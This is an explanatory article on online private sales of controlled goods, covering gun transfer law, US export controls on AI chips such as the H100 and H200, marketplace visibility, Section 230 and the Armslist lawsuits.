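# Online marketplaces and private sales of controlled items: guns, restricted goods and AI chips

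## Private sales, transfer reporting and what a marketplace can see

A private sale is a sale by someone who is not a licensed dealer, an authorized distributor or a regular trader in the item. Private sales become a regulatory problem when they involve controlled items, which people may lawfully own but whose sale, export or buyers the law restricts. Guns are the best-known American example. Advanced AI processors became another in October 2022, when the United States began restricting their export to China.

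Laws on controlled items mostly apply to dealers and exporters, who must check buyers, keep records or apply for licenses. When one private owner sells to another, often nobody has these duties, and the sale leaves no record that an authority could consult. A transfer report, which notifies an authority that a controlled item has changed owner or location, is one way to create that record. The owner could file it, or the website that carried the advertisement could, since many private sales begin online and the site's operator often knows who is selling what. American courts, legislators and marketplaces have dealt with versions of this idea for guns, ivory, pill presses and other goods, and it has come up again in proposals to track AI chips.

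### A handgun sold through a classified advertisement

If a man advertises a used handgun online and sells it for cash to a stranger from the same state, federal law does not require him to run a background check, keep a record or report the sale, though state law may. According to *Firearms Questions and Answers*, published by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers, an owner may transfer a gun to an unlicensed resident of the same state unless he knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that federal law prohibits the buyer from having one. If the buyer lives in another state, the gun must go to a licensed dealer in that state, who has the buyer fill in a federal form and runs a background check before handing it over.

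Gun dealers must check buyers through an FBI system and keep sales records so that police can trace crime guns, according to ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining “Engaged in the Business” as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026). The *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Revising Regulations Defining ‘Engaged in the Business’”* (2026) by Everytown, a gun-control group, adds that dealers must answer trace requests and report lost guns, stolen guns and multiple sales. But federal law does not require even a dealer to report the transfer of a single handgun, so the record stays in the shop until investigators ask for it. A private sale involves no check and leaves no dealer record of the new owner. A private seller may also sell a handgun to an 18-year-old from the same state, while a dealer may not sell one to anyone under 21.

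Whether a seller needs a license depends on whether he is "engaged in the business" of dealing. Since 2022 the statute has covered anyone who regularly buys and resells guns mainly for profit, even if he doesn't make a living from it. In ATF's example, a person who buys ten handguns of one model and starts selling them at a flea market three days later needs a license. Someone who sells two guns from a personal collection in two isolated transactions does not. In 2024 ATF issued a rule that tried to clarify the definition with presumptions, one of which treated repeated resale within 30 days of purchase as dealing. ATF proposed to repeal the presumptions in May 2026, and in June a federal court in Texas vacated the whole rule. *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026), published by a gun-rights outlet, reports that ATF has appealed and that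 its director wants to keep some of the rule's definitions and its guidance for dealers who are closing down. The statutory definition applies regardless of the outcome of the appeal.

A buyer may be unable to tell whether a seller needs a license. In 2019, a man who had failed a background check at a licensed dealer bought an AR-15-style rifle without a check from a seller he found online. He used it to shoot 32 people in Midland and Odessa, Texas, killing seven. A court later sentenced the seller for dealing without a license. Unlicensed sellers figured in nearly 41% of the trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021, according to agency data that Everytown cites. This figure covers only cases investigators chose to open, so it doesn't measure how often private sales in general involve wrongdoing.

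Some states require more. Giffords, another gun-control group, counts 22 that require background checks on some or all private buyers. The rules vary. The Trace (2023), a news outlet that covers gun violence, described a Pennsylvania requirement limited to handguns, permit systems in Illinois and Massachusetts that check the buyer in advance instead of at each sale, and common exemptions for relatives. *Background checks of firearms buyers*, a section of the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, requires private sellers to go through a licensed dealer, who runs the check, but only for sales at gun shows and sales that result from an advertisement. Giffords notes that a sale that grows out of a conversation between two people is exempt, but that online posts count as advertisements. A website listing in Maine is therefore evidence that the seller had to have the buyer checked.

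### A used server sold online

Suppose a company in Texas has bought newer machines and lists an old server online with eight Nvidia H100s inside, and a firm in Virginia buys it. The H100 is a data-center GPU, a processor used to train and run AI models. Dealing in such chips requires no federal license, so the sale has no counterpart to the licensed gun dealer. Export law gives neither party a general duty to run a check on the other, keep a record of the sale or report it.

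The closest law is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the EAR apply to GPU hardware "in perpetuity", not just to the first sale. A license may be necessary to export a chip from the United States, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to make what the EAR call an in-country transfer. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines that last term as a change of end user or end use "within the same foreign country". Because a sale from Texas to Virginia takes place entirely within the United States, it is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer, and it triggers neither a license requirement nor the reports BIS requires for some foreign shipments.

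The Texas seller can still violate the export rules by going ahead with a transaction knowing that someone has broken them or is about to, as Greenberg Traurig points out. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and a seller who deliberately avoids learning the facts can count as knowing them. Like a private gun seller, he is liable if he sells despite what he knows or has good reason to suspect, but he has no general duty to find out more.

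A check on a gun sale mostly has to establish who the buyer is. Federal law bars certain people from having a gun, and the FBI system exists to identify them, though a private seller can use it only through a dealer. For a chip sale, the main questions are where the hardware will go and who will use it there. A Virginia firm may own any number of H100s. The offense comes later, if the chips are diverted, meaning moved to a user or country that the export rules do not allow. Anyone can search BIS's Entity List of restricted parties in a minute, but a clean result on the day of sale is weak evidence of where the server will be a year later.

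### The export rules for AI chips in December 2026

Whether a chip needs an export license depends on the destination, the end user and the end use. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a shipment that needs no license for its destination may still need one because of the buyer or the purpose. The same is true of transfers within a foreign country.

The United States now allows some sales of Nvidia's better chips to China. In May 2026 TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* cited a Reuters report that the United States had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD, to buy the H200, a successor to the H100. From December 2025 through May 2026, the United States approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to records that a House committee released in November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.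 Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). All four Chinese companies that the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

However, approvals are a poor guide to deliveries. The committee's records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China also controls imports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, it admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licenses that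 it grants case by case, and most of each company's US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 units, must stay outside the mainland. A Chinese buyer without a US license cannot lawfully import an H200 from the United States, which leaves room for resellers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these destinations to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recent prosecutions help explain the choice. In a Los Angeles case described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with papers that looked valid, because neither destination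 required a license at the time.

The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. A private resale of the eight-GPU server between two Malaysian firms now needs a license, while the same resale between Texas and Virginia needs nothing. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but only if the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American law already contains something close to a transfer report for AI chips, though only for certain transactions abroad. The older license requirements remain in place for China and a longer list of countries, and for buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

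The same rule restricts data centers that rent computing power to companies from those places. It applies above 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers like the one in the example. A single resale falls far below it. But Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Second-hand buyers abroad therefore take on duties that their seller may not have mentioned. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and details may change.

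### What a site can see

How much a website could do about either sale depends on how much of the deal it handles. A classifieds site, such as Craigslist or the gun advertising site Armslist, shows advertisements and leaves payment and delivery to the buyer and seller. A transaction marketplace, such as eBay, also handles payment and sometimes storage or shipping.

| Stage | Classifieds site | Transaction marketplace | What the operator could do |
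|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Text, photographs, price, the account's earlier listings | The same, plus the identity and bank details needed to pay the seller | Block the item; demand a serial number or proof of a license |
| Messages | Those sent through the site, until the parties swap phone numbers | Usually more, since the parties return to the site to pay | Flag a request to misdescribe goods or ship them abroad |
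| Payment | Usually nothing | Payer, amount and date | Hold the money until a check clears; record the sale |
| Shipping | Usually nothing | Delivery address and tracking; the goods themselves if they pass through its warehouse | Refuse an address; inspect the item; file a transfer report |

The listing is usually the only stage of a sale that outsiders, as well as the operator, can see. Everytown's researchers collected more than 9 million Armslist posts between 2018 and 2020. About 68% of the posts offered firearms for sale, and 78% of those came from unlicensed sellers. An operator can also compare everything one account has posted. Listing thirty handguns in two months, most new in the box, would suggest that the seller is dealing without a license, and the operator is likely to notice this pattern before ATF does.

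A listing shows only that someone offered an item. When an advertisement disappears from a classifieds site, the owner may have sold the gun, changed his mind or let the post expire, and the operator seldom knows which. The operator could block the advertisement or tell an authority about the offer, but it could not write a useful transfer report, because it has neither the buyer's name nor the date of sale. A transaction marketplace has both. It can also make payment conditional on a check, which gives it leverage that a classifieds site lacks. But people who dislike the check can leave the marketplace and agree on the deal by phone.

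Even a transaction marketplace has limited knowledge of where chips go and who buys them. Its records would show the server going to an address in Virginia, but that address may belong to a freight forwarder that sends the machine overseas the next week. The name on the account may also mislead. In a Tampa case that EconoTimes describes, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which they say had never completed a real-estate deal, served as the buyer of GPUs bound for China. Checking such a name against a screening list might well turn up nothing, though a person might block the sale after asking why a realtor needed the hardware. Serial numbers help only if they stay with the machine. The same article reports a recording from December 2025 in which a broker and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection. A photograph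 of a label in an online listing is even easier to fake.

### Section 230

American websites have had little legal reason to use the information they can see. Congress added Section 230 to the Communications Act in 1996, and its paragraph (c)(1) bars courts from treating a website as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content ...". If a user posts an unlawful offer, the injured party can sue the user but generally cannot sue the site for publishing it. The protection does not cover material the site helped create or develop. Courts have disagreed over how much of a marketplace's design counts as publishing, an issue at the center of the lawsuits against Armslist. Paragraph (c)(2) protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith, which lowers the legal risk of an item ban (a marketplace's own rule against listing a class of goods).

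Section 230 makes an exception for federal criminal law, so prosecutors can charge a website that knowingly takes part in an illegal gun sale or a willful export violation. The exception does not mention civil penalties, which mattered when the federal government sued eBay. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it. A state that wants websites to check gun buyers must therefore write the requirement so that it does not treat the site as the publisher of the advertisement, whereas Congress can simply pass a new statute.

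## The lawsuits against Armslist

Most American case law on websites that advertise guns comes from lawsuits against Armslist. At least five of the suits followed shootings, and Armslist won them all. The plaintiffs, mostly relatives of people killed with guns advertised on the site, argued that its operators had designed it to suit buyers who couldn't pass a background check. Judges rejected the claims for several reasons, including Section 230.

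### How Armslist worked

Armslist let owners post guns for sale and buyers post "want to buy" advertisements. Buyers and sellers could reach each other through a contact form, or through a phone number or email address in the post. According to the allegations in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Daniel v. Armslist, LLC* (2019), the site earned revenue from advertising and took no part in the sales.

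The plaintiffs objected most to a search filter that hid licensed dealers and showed only private sellers, who were not required in Wisconsin to run background checks on buyers.

Armslist didn't require accounts, and a label beside each advertisement showed whether the poster had registered. The plaintiffs in *Richard Webber v. Armslist, LLC* (2023), decided by the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin (the Seventh Circuit), said that the site labeled everything from people without accounts as a private-party listing. Buyers did not have to show that they could lawfully own a gun. Users could flag a post as a scam, overpriced or miscategorized, and Armslist deleted some posts based on these flags, but it offered no flag for an illegal sale.

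The plaintiffs said Armslist could have required buyers to open an account with a name, address and phone number. In states that put criminal records online, it could have asked buyers to upload their own record before it approved the account. It could also have withheld contact details until it had confirmed that both sides could lawfully trade. Withholding these details would have given Armslist some of the leverage that classifieds sites normally lack, because people can't finish a deal elsewhere until they can reach each other. Later plaintiffs also proposed identity checks by credit card, delivery through a licensed dealer, a waiting period and action against high-volume sellers, and said that other online gun marketplaces had adopted similar safeguards.

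Armslist's terms of use required users to promise not to use the site for anything illegal, and gave a contact number for ATF. Armslist also warned that it did not investigate whether anyone could legally buy or sell, and that buyers and sellers alone were responsible for making sure their transactions were legal.

Judges decided the Illinois and Wisconsin cases on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. The courts therefore did not establish how many illegal sales began on Armslist or whether its owners wanted them.

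### Vesely: no duty to a stranger

After Jitka Vesel rejected him, Demetry Smirnov shot and killed her in Illinois with a handgun he had found advertised on Armslist. The sale was illegal because Smirnov lived in Canada and the seller, Benedict Ladera, lived in Washington state, according to the ABA Journal's *Website that facilitated sale of gun used in fatal shooting*. Smirnov received a life sentence, and Ladera served more than a year in prison.

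Vesel's brother, Alex Vesely, sued Armslist for negligence with lawyers from the Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence, a gun-control group. They argued that Armslist owed the public a duty to run its site in a "commercially reasonable manner". They also said its design encouraged people to evade gun laws by making it easy to find sellers "in any and all states" (quoted by NRA-ILA (2014), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association). The argument about interstate searches fitted the facts well, since where the two men lived made the sale illegal.

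A negligence claim requires a duty of care. Under Illinois law, a private person generally has no duty to protect someone from a third party's crime unless the two have a "special relationship", such as that between an innkeeper and a guest. In August 2014 the Seventh Circuit held that Armslist and Vesel had no relationship. It also rejected the argument that Armslist had encouraged the crime, writing that letting people use a lawful service was "far removed from encouraging them to commit an illegal act".

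The opinion doesn't mention Section 230. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Online Marketplaces Facilitating Gun Sales Don’t Kill People. People Kill People* that this makes the ruling more powerful, because a marketplace can rely on it even where Section 230 is unavailable. He knows of no federal law that makes it a crime to publish another person's gun advertisement. Prosecutors could still accuse a site of conspiring with its users, and he thinks the cost of defending such a case would almost certainly put Armslist out of business even if it won.

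### Daniel: Section 230 and "neutral tools"

In October 2012 a Wisconsin court issued a restraining order against Radcliffe Haughton, who had assaulted his wife, Zina Daniel Haughton, and threatened to kill her. The order barred him from having a gun for four years. He posted on Armslist that he wanted a handgun with a high-capacity magazine "asap", then answered an advertisement from a private seller, Devin Linn. On October 20 they met in a McDonald's parking lot, where Linn sold him a semiautomatic handgun and ammunition for $500. The next day Haughton went to the spa in Brookfield where his wife worked. He killed her and two other people, wounded four and shot himself.

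Her daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, who was in the building, sued Armslist for negligence, public nuisance, aiding and abetting, and several other torts. According to her complaint, Haughton searched only on Armslist because he knew a licensed dealer would turn him away and feared that a private seller in his own community might expose his plan to the police.

The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals reinstated it in April 2018. Foley & Lardner's *Wisconsin Court of Appeals Reinstates Tort Claims Against Operator of Firearms-Classifieds Website* attributes that decision to a plain-meaning reading of the statute. The appeals judges reasoned that nothing in Section 230 concerns website design, and they regarded the search functions as Armslist's own content. The state Supreme Court reversed them a year later, with one dissent.

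To get around Section 230, Daniel had to show either that Armslist had helped develop Linn's advertisement or that her claims did not treat Armslist as a publisher.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether Armslist had developed the advertisement by asking whether it had contributed materially to what made the advertisement unlawful. This test comes from a federal case about Roommates.com, a housing site that made users state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and what they wanted in a roommate. Housing law forbade those questions, so the site was responsible for them. It was not responsible for the racist preferences some users wrote in an open comments box, because the box was a "neutral tool" that people could use for proper or improper purposes.

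The same feature may be neutral on one site and not on another. A dating site could have used the same drop-down menus as Roommates.com and kept its protection, because people may lawfully choose a partner by sex or sexual orientation. The Wisconsin judges applied this reasoning to guns. The state allowed private sales without a background check or waiting period, so the private-seller filter had a lawful use and was neutral. The judges described the missing safeguards, such as accounts and a flag for illegal posts, as voluntary precautions that federal law permits but does not require.

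The test does not depend on how often people use a feature unlawfully. Even if nine in ten users of the filter were trying to avoid a background check, the tenth user's lawful purpose would be enough to keep it neutral. The result depends partly on state gun law. Where every private buyer needs a check, the argument for the filter is weaker, although someone could still use it to find a private owner and then complete the sale through a dealer.

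Daniel also alleged that Armslist's owners had intended to make illegal sales easier. The majority considered this irrelevant because Section 230(c)(1) has no good-faith requirement. It relied on a federal ruling that had protected Backpage, a classifieds site, from a lawsuit by sex trafficking victims who said its operators had designed it to help traffickers. It declined to follow the Washington Supreme Court, which had let a similar lawsuit against Backpage go ahead. The majority worried that any competent lawyer could allege bad intent, and that a website would then have to pay for long litigation even if it eventually won.

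The majority also rejected her claim that Armslist should have screened buyers and monitored sales. In its view, this meant that Armslist should have controlled access to other people's advertisements, which is a publisher's job whatever the plaintiff calls the tort. The judges called the attempt to describe this as Armslist's own misconduct "artful pleading".

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley dissented. She thought the majority had replaced Daniel's complaint with one that was easier to dismiss. Daniel was suing over a filter that Armslist alone had made, which let buyers exclude every seller who had to run a background check, rather than over anything Linn or Haughton had written. For Bradley, "the design itself is the creation of content", and a site has no immunity for content it creates.

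The disagreement is about whether sorting other people's advertisements is part of publishing them. Any classifieds site has to arrange its listings somehow, so Section 230 would protect little if every filter counted as the site's own content. But Bradley's dissent did not depend on a rule that broad. It would have let Daniel try to prove her allegation that this filter existed to exploit the background-check exception.

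Daniel asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Armslist's *Opposition to Petition for Certiorari* (2019) described the company as a classified ads service that faced claims over information that third parties provided. The justices declined to hear the appeal.

Armslist won a Massachusetts case, *Stokinger v. Armslist*, on the same ground in March 2020. A police officer had sued after being shot by a man who got his gun illegally from someone who had acquired it through Armslist. The trial court followed *Daniel*. Goldman reports in *Armslist Wins Another Section 230 Ruling* that the judge treated the site's alleged knowledge of trafficking as irrelevant and did not rule on the negligence claim. The judge called it a "quite legitimate question" whether sites like Armslist should operate as they do, but said that Congress had to answer it. Congress had already amended Section 230 in 2018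 in response to the Backpage litigation, and could amend it again to cover gun sales.

### Webber and Bauer: Wisconsin tort law

Two more killings led to lawsuits in federal court in Wisconsin. After police arrested Robert Schmidt for domestic violence, a court barred him from having guns. On January 8, 2018, he bought one from a private seller, Brock Verstagen, through Armslist. The next day, he killed his estranged wife, Sara Schmidt, and himself. Her father, Richard Webber, sued on behalf of her estate.

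The gun in the other case changed hands more times before the shooting. Thomas Caldwell advertised a Glock pistol on Armslist, and Ron Jones of Milwaukee bought it in 2017. Jones resold it, and it eventually reached Shomari Legghette, whose criminal record barred him from owning a gun. In February 2018 Legghette used it to kill Paul Bauer, a Chicago police commander. Caldwell was later convicted of dealing in guns without a license. Bauer's widow, Erin, sued Armslist.

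Both district judges refused to apply Section 230. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reading of the federal statute did not bind them, and they thought the Seventh Circuit gave websites less protection than other federal courts did. In *Webber v. Armslist LLC* (2021), Judge William Griesbach of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin reasoned that the lawsuit concerned the defendants' own conduct in creating a risky service. He cited a 2020 statement by Justice Clarence Thomas questioning whether Section 230 should block claims about defective design. Goldman strongly disagrees in *Armslist Loses Two Section 230 Rulings, But Still Defeats Both Lawsuits* (2021), noting that courts elsewhere have repeatedly rejected such claims.

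The plaintiffs also didn't have to show a special relationship, as Vesely had failed to do, because people in Wisconsin owe a duty of care whenever they can foresee that their conduct may harm someone. Griesbach found that Webber had adequately alleged both a duty and a breach. Chief Judge Pamela Pepper reached the same conclusion in *Bauer*, where the alleged breaches included failing to identify, remove or report people who sold large numbers of guns.

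Both cases then failed on causation. Griesbach thought it more plausible that Schmidt would have found another gun, or another way to kill, than that his wife would have lived. Pepper held that no reasonable person would regard the website's structure as a cause of the commander's death. Griesbach added that Wisconsin public policy barred the claim anyway, because the killing was too remote from Armslist's conduct and liability "would likely destroy their business". He accepted that there might be good reasons to prohibit websites like Armslist, but thought elected representatives should decide.

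The Seventh Circuit affirmed both dismissals in June 2023 without deciding whether Section 230 applied, but its discussion of the statute was fairly favorable to the plaintiffs. The judges wrote that Section 230 is not a comprehensive immunity and may not protect a site against claims about its own content. They compared the allegations to those against Grokster, a company accused of designing software to encourage people to copy music illegally.

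Wisconsin's handgun statute already addressed most of the precautions the plaintiffs proposed. The statute required licensed dealers to identify buyers, run background checks and keep records, but it exempted private sellers. It imposed no waiting period because the legislature had repealed a 48-hour one in 2015. The court concluded that requiring these precautions of Armslist through a negligence suit would contradict the legislature's choices about whom to regulate.

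The statute didn't cover the plaintiffs' other three proposals, which were that Armslist should have monitored high-volume sellers, let users flag illegal conduct and posted current information about gun laws. The court found that none of these would plausibly have prevented the deaths. Users could already report suspicious posts to ATF through the number in the terms of use, and the plaintiffs alleged no facts about how better legal information would have changed anyone's behavior.

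The claim about high-volume sellers was the most promising, since Caldwell was an unlicensed dealer. It failed because Erin Bauer had not alleged that the law barred Jones, his buyer, from having a gun. She said only that Jones "may have feared" failing a background check. The court focused on what a check on Jones would have shown, and addressed less fully her allegation that Armslist should have removed Caldwell. Removing him would have stopped this sale whether or not Jones could pass a check. Jones might have bought a different gun elsewhere, but no court heard evidence on that.

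The judges also relied on two public policy factors that Wisconsin courts use to limit negligence claims. The first is whether liability would be out of proportion to the defendant's fault. In an earlier case, the state Supreme Court had refused to hold a man liable for breaking a promise to drive a drunk person home, partly because even a host who served the alcohol would have been immune. The judges reasoned similarly that Verstagen had no duty to run a background check on Schmidt, so it made little sense to impose one on the website that carried Verstagen's advertisement. The second factor is whether liability would have a sensible stopping point. The court thought a ruling for the plaintiffs would remove Wisconsin's distinction between dealers and everyone else.

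The claims for conspiracy, and for aiding and abetting in *Bauer*, failed because they required intent. The alleged facts were consistent with a plan to supply criminals, but the court thought it more likely that Armslist had designed its site for private sales, which are legal. It compared the site's disclaimers to a "swim at your own risk" sign at a hotel pool. Goldman (2023) reports in *Armslist Defeats Lawsuits Over Illegal Gun Sales (Without Section 230's Help)* that the full Seventh Circuit later declined to rehear the cases. Goldman was baffled that the panel never cited *Vesely*.

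### The case for liability

The Brady Center also represented Yasmeen Daniel. The American Medical Association and the Wisconsin Medical Society filed a joint brief in her case, as did Everytown and several groups that work against domestic violence.

The plaintiffs' best argument begins with the private-seller filter. Sellers wrote the advertisements, but Armslist chose to sort them by whether the seller was a licensed dealer, which is what a person who can't pass a background check wants to know. Holding the company responsible for that choice does not require holding it responsible for anything the sellers wrote.

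By 2018 Armslist also had good reason to foresee the danger. Haughton had used the site to buy a gun in the same state, also in violation of a court's ban, more than five years before Robert Schmidt did. Webber's complaint said the Brookfield shooting and an earlier killing in Oak Brook, Illinois, had put Armslist on notice that prohibited buyers were using the site to obtain murder weapons. Safeguards such as mandatory accounts would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

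Griesbach's assumption that Schmidt would have found another weapon is open to question. In both domestic-violence cases, the husband killed within about a day of buying the gun, and the police might have learned of his plans if he had needed to ask around for one. Daniel alleged that Haughton avoided other sources for this reason. Someone determined to kill may well find another way, but how much harder that would have been without Armslist is a factual question that a judge can't answer well from the complaint alone.

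*Safety Off*, an article in the NYU Journal of Legislation and Public Policy, argues that the majority view of Section 230 treats online and offline conduct inconsistently. People can be liable offline for helping others cause harm, for example through conspiracy or aiding and abetting, but under the majority view, the article argues, these claims are nearly impossible to bring when the help takes place on a website. Wisconsin's Court of Appeals once let a victim sue a gun dealer whose employee had illegally sold a gun to a minor. Griesbach distinguished that case because the dealer had made the illegal sale itself, while Armslist had sold nothing.

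### The case for Armslist

A buyer with a clean record may prefer a private sale for reasons other than evading a background check, and where such sales are legal, a site that helps him find one helps him do something lawful. If legislators object to these sales, they can require a background check on every buyer, as some states do. A negligence verdict would in effect impose that requirement on one website, while the seller, who meets the buyer, could still sell without asking any questions.

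Defenders of Section 230 worry mainly about other websites. After the 2018 appeals ruling in *Daniel*, the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warned that nothing in the statute is specific to guns or even to advertising. If a plaintiff can avoid the statute by criticizing a site's design, others could do the same against review sites, search engines and forums. Ballard Spahr's *Gun Sales Platform Seeks Reversal of Ruling* (2018) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Copia Institute and a technology trade association filed briefs when Armslist sought review.

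They also value Section 230 for ending cases early. Goldman calls it a "procedural fast lane" to an outcome the defendant would reach anyway. Without it, as in *Webber*, a website has to argue about duty, causation and state policy, and a smaller company might settle or close before it won. This concern is real, but the Armslist cases show its limits, since the company defeated Webber and Bauer on motions to dismiss without the statute's protection.

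The argument that legislatures should decide is stronger. It does not depend on a contested reading of Section 230, and it fits the facts in Wisconsin, where legislators had regulated gun sales in detail but left out private sellers and websites. It applies only to duties created by judges, so it gives no reason to oppose a statute that requires a marketplace to check buyers, keep records or report sales.

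### What repealing Section 230 would change

Armslist won because it owed Vesel no duty of care under Illinois law, because Section 230 barred Daniel's claims, and because Webber and Bauer could not show causation or overcome Wisconsin's public policy limits. Repealing Section 230 would remove only the defense that worked against Daniel and in the Massachusetts case. It would not create a duty for websites to run checks, and a plaintiff with the same facts as Vesely would still lose in Illinois.

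Repeal would matter more in some states than in others. The Massachusetts judge never considered whether Armslist had been negligent, so another plaintiff there could still raise the question. Wisconsin's highest court has not decided it either, and Wisconsin judges are free to reject the Seventh Circuit's prediction of how they would rule.

Congress has considered removing Section 230 protection from gun sites alone. In September 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill under which Section 230(c)(1) "shall not apply to an online firearms marketplace", as quoted in *Accountability for Online Firearms Marketplaces Act of 2021*, a page by the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group that opposed the bill. The sponsors named Armslist as a target. Feinstein said the bill would hold accountable "those who turn a blind eye to illegal gun sales", according to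 Vote Smart's *Feinstein, Blumenthal, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Hold Online Gun Marketplaces Accountable*. *This Might Be the Most-Dishonest Bill of the Year* (2021), in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, called the bill's label extremely misleading.

The House version had three cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Accountability for Online Firearms Marketplaces Act of 2022* (2022). Digital Policy Alert's *Accountability for Online Firearms Marketplaces Act of 2021* records that the Senate bill lapsed in January 2023, and neither version seems to have been reintroduced since. If passed, the quoted provision would have let plaintiffs argue their claims, but it would not have specified what Armslist should do differently.

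A broader proposal, the Sunset Section 230 Act, has more support. It would repeal the whole section two years after enactment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*. *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025), from the Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, lists five Republicans and five Democrats as the original sponsors. They introduced the bill in December 2025, mainly out of concern about social media. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

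Courts may narrow Section 230 before Congress does. No major ruling on a gun-advertising site seems to have followed *Webber*, but judges have become more receptive to complaints about website design. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly induce compulsive use by children. A month earlier, a California jury had found Meta and YouTube liable in a similar case, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). Goldman argues in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the Massachusetts decision "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" the statute's use in that state.

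The decision weakens the reasoning of the 2020 Armslist ruling, in which a court in the same state rejected a claim about the site's design, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the result. Massachusetts alleged that Instagram's features harm children through compulsive use, regardless of what they view. Armslist's filter did no harm until a seller posted a gun and a dangerous person bought it, so a judge could still treat the advertisement as essential to the claim.

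Sites that handle transactions have less protection in Massachusetts. In 2021 the same court denied immunity to Turo, a car-sharing site whose users rented out vehicles at Boston's Logan Airport against airport rules. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Massachusetts Supreme Court issues confusing decision on Section 230*, the court did so because Turo had created its own material advertising the airport, and because it had facilitated the rentals, which went well beyond hosting offers. The second reason would not apply to a classifieds site like Armslist, but it could apply to a transaction marketplace such as eBay.

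## Marketplace bans on guns, ivory and military surplus, and what they achieved

No court made Armslist screen its users, but some general marketplaces have voluntarily banned certain goods. eBay banned guns in 1999 and most ivory in 2009, and by 2011 Craigslist also had a rule against gun advertisements.

Banning an item may reduce listings, make the remaining ones harder to find, or reduce sales. These effects don't always occur together. If a site deletes an advertisement for a pistol, the owner can repost it in different words or sell the pistol elsewhere. Researchers mostly count listings because sales are harder to observe, especially on classifieds sites.

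### How marketplaces enforce a ban

eBay screens listings before they appear. Michael Carson, an eBay policy manager, described the system at a 2014 workshop on used chemical equipment, some of which can help make weapons. According to the National Research Council's *The Internet as a Secondary Market* (2014), eBay had about 650 million live listings at the time and 54 policies on prohibited and restricted items. Its filter, called eLVIS, checked each new listing against more than 20,000 rules, and a single rule could contain up to a thousand keywords. The keywords came from eBay's staff, users, industry, regulators and law enforcement. For goods under export controls, the filter also considered the item's category, the buyer's location and the countries to which the seller offered to ship.

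eLVIS rejected some listings outright and held others for an employee to review. eBay aimed to finish these reviews within six hours, though some took a day. Sellers could often correct the problem. Someone who listed night-vision goggles, for example, received a message explaining that the goggles could not leave the United States and that the listing could go ahead if it excluded foreign shipping. Carson said that most users complied once they knew the rules.

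Catching prohibited items that get past the filter depends on someone noticing them. In *Internet Sales*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, Kutz (2008) described how eBay and Craigslist handled this. eBay had one team that looked for prohibited items and another that worked with police, and it could cancel listings and restrict or suspend accounts. Craigslist had about 25 employees and relied mainly on users to flag bad advertisements. A Craigslist manager told investigators that he was the company's only fraud investigator.

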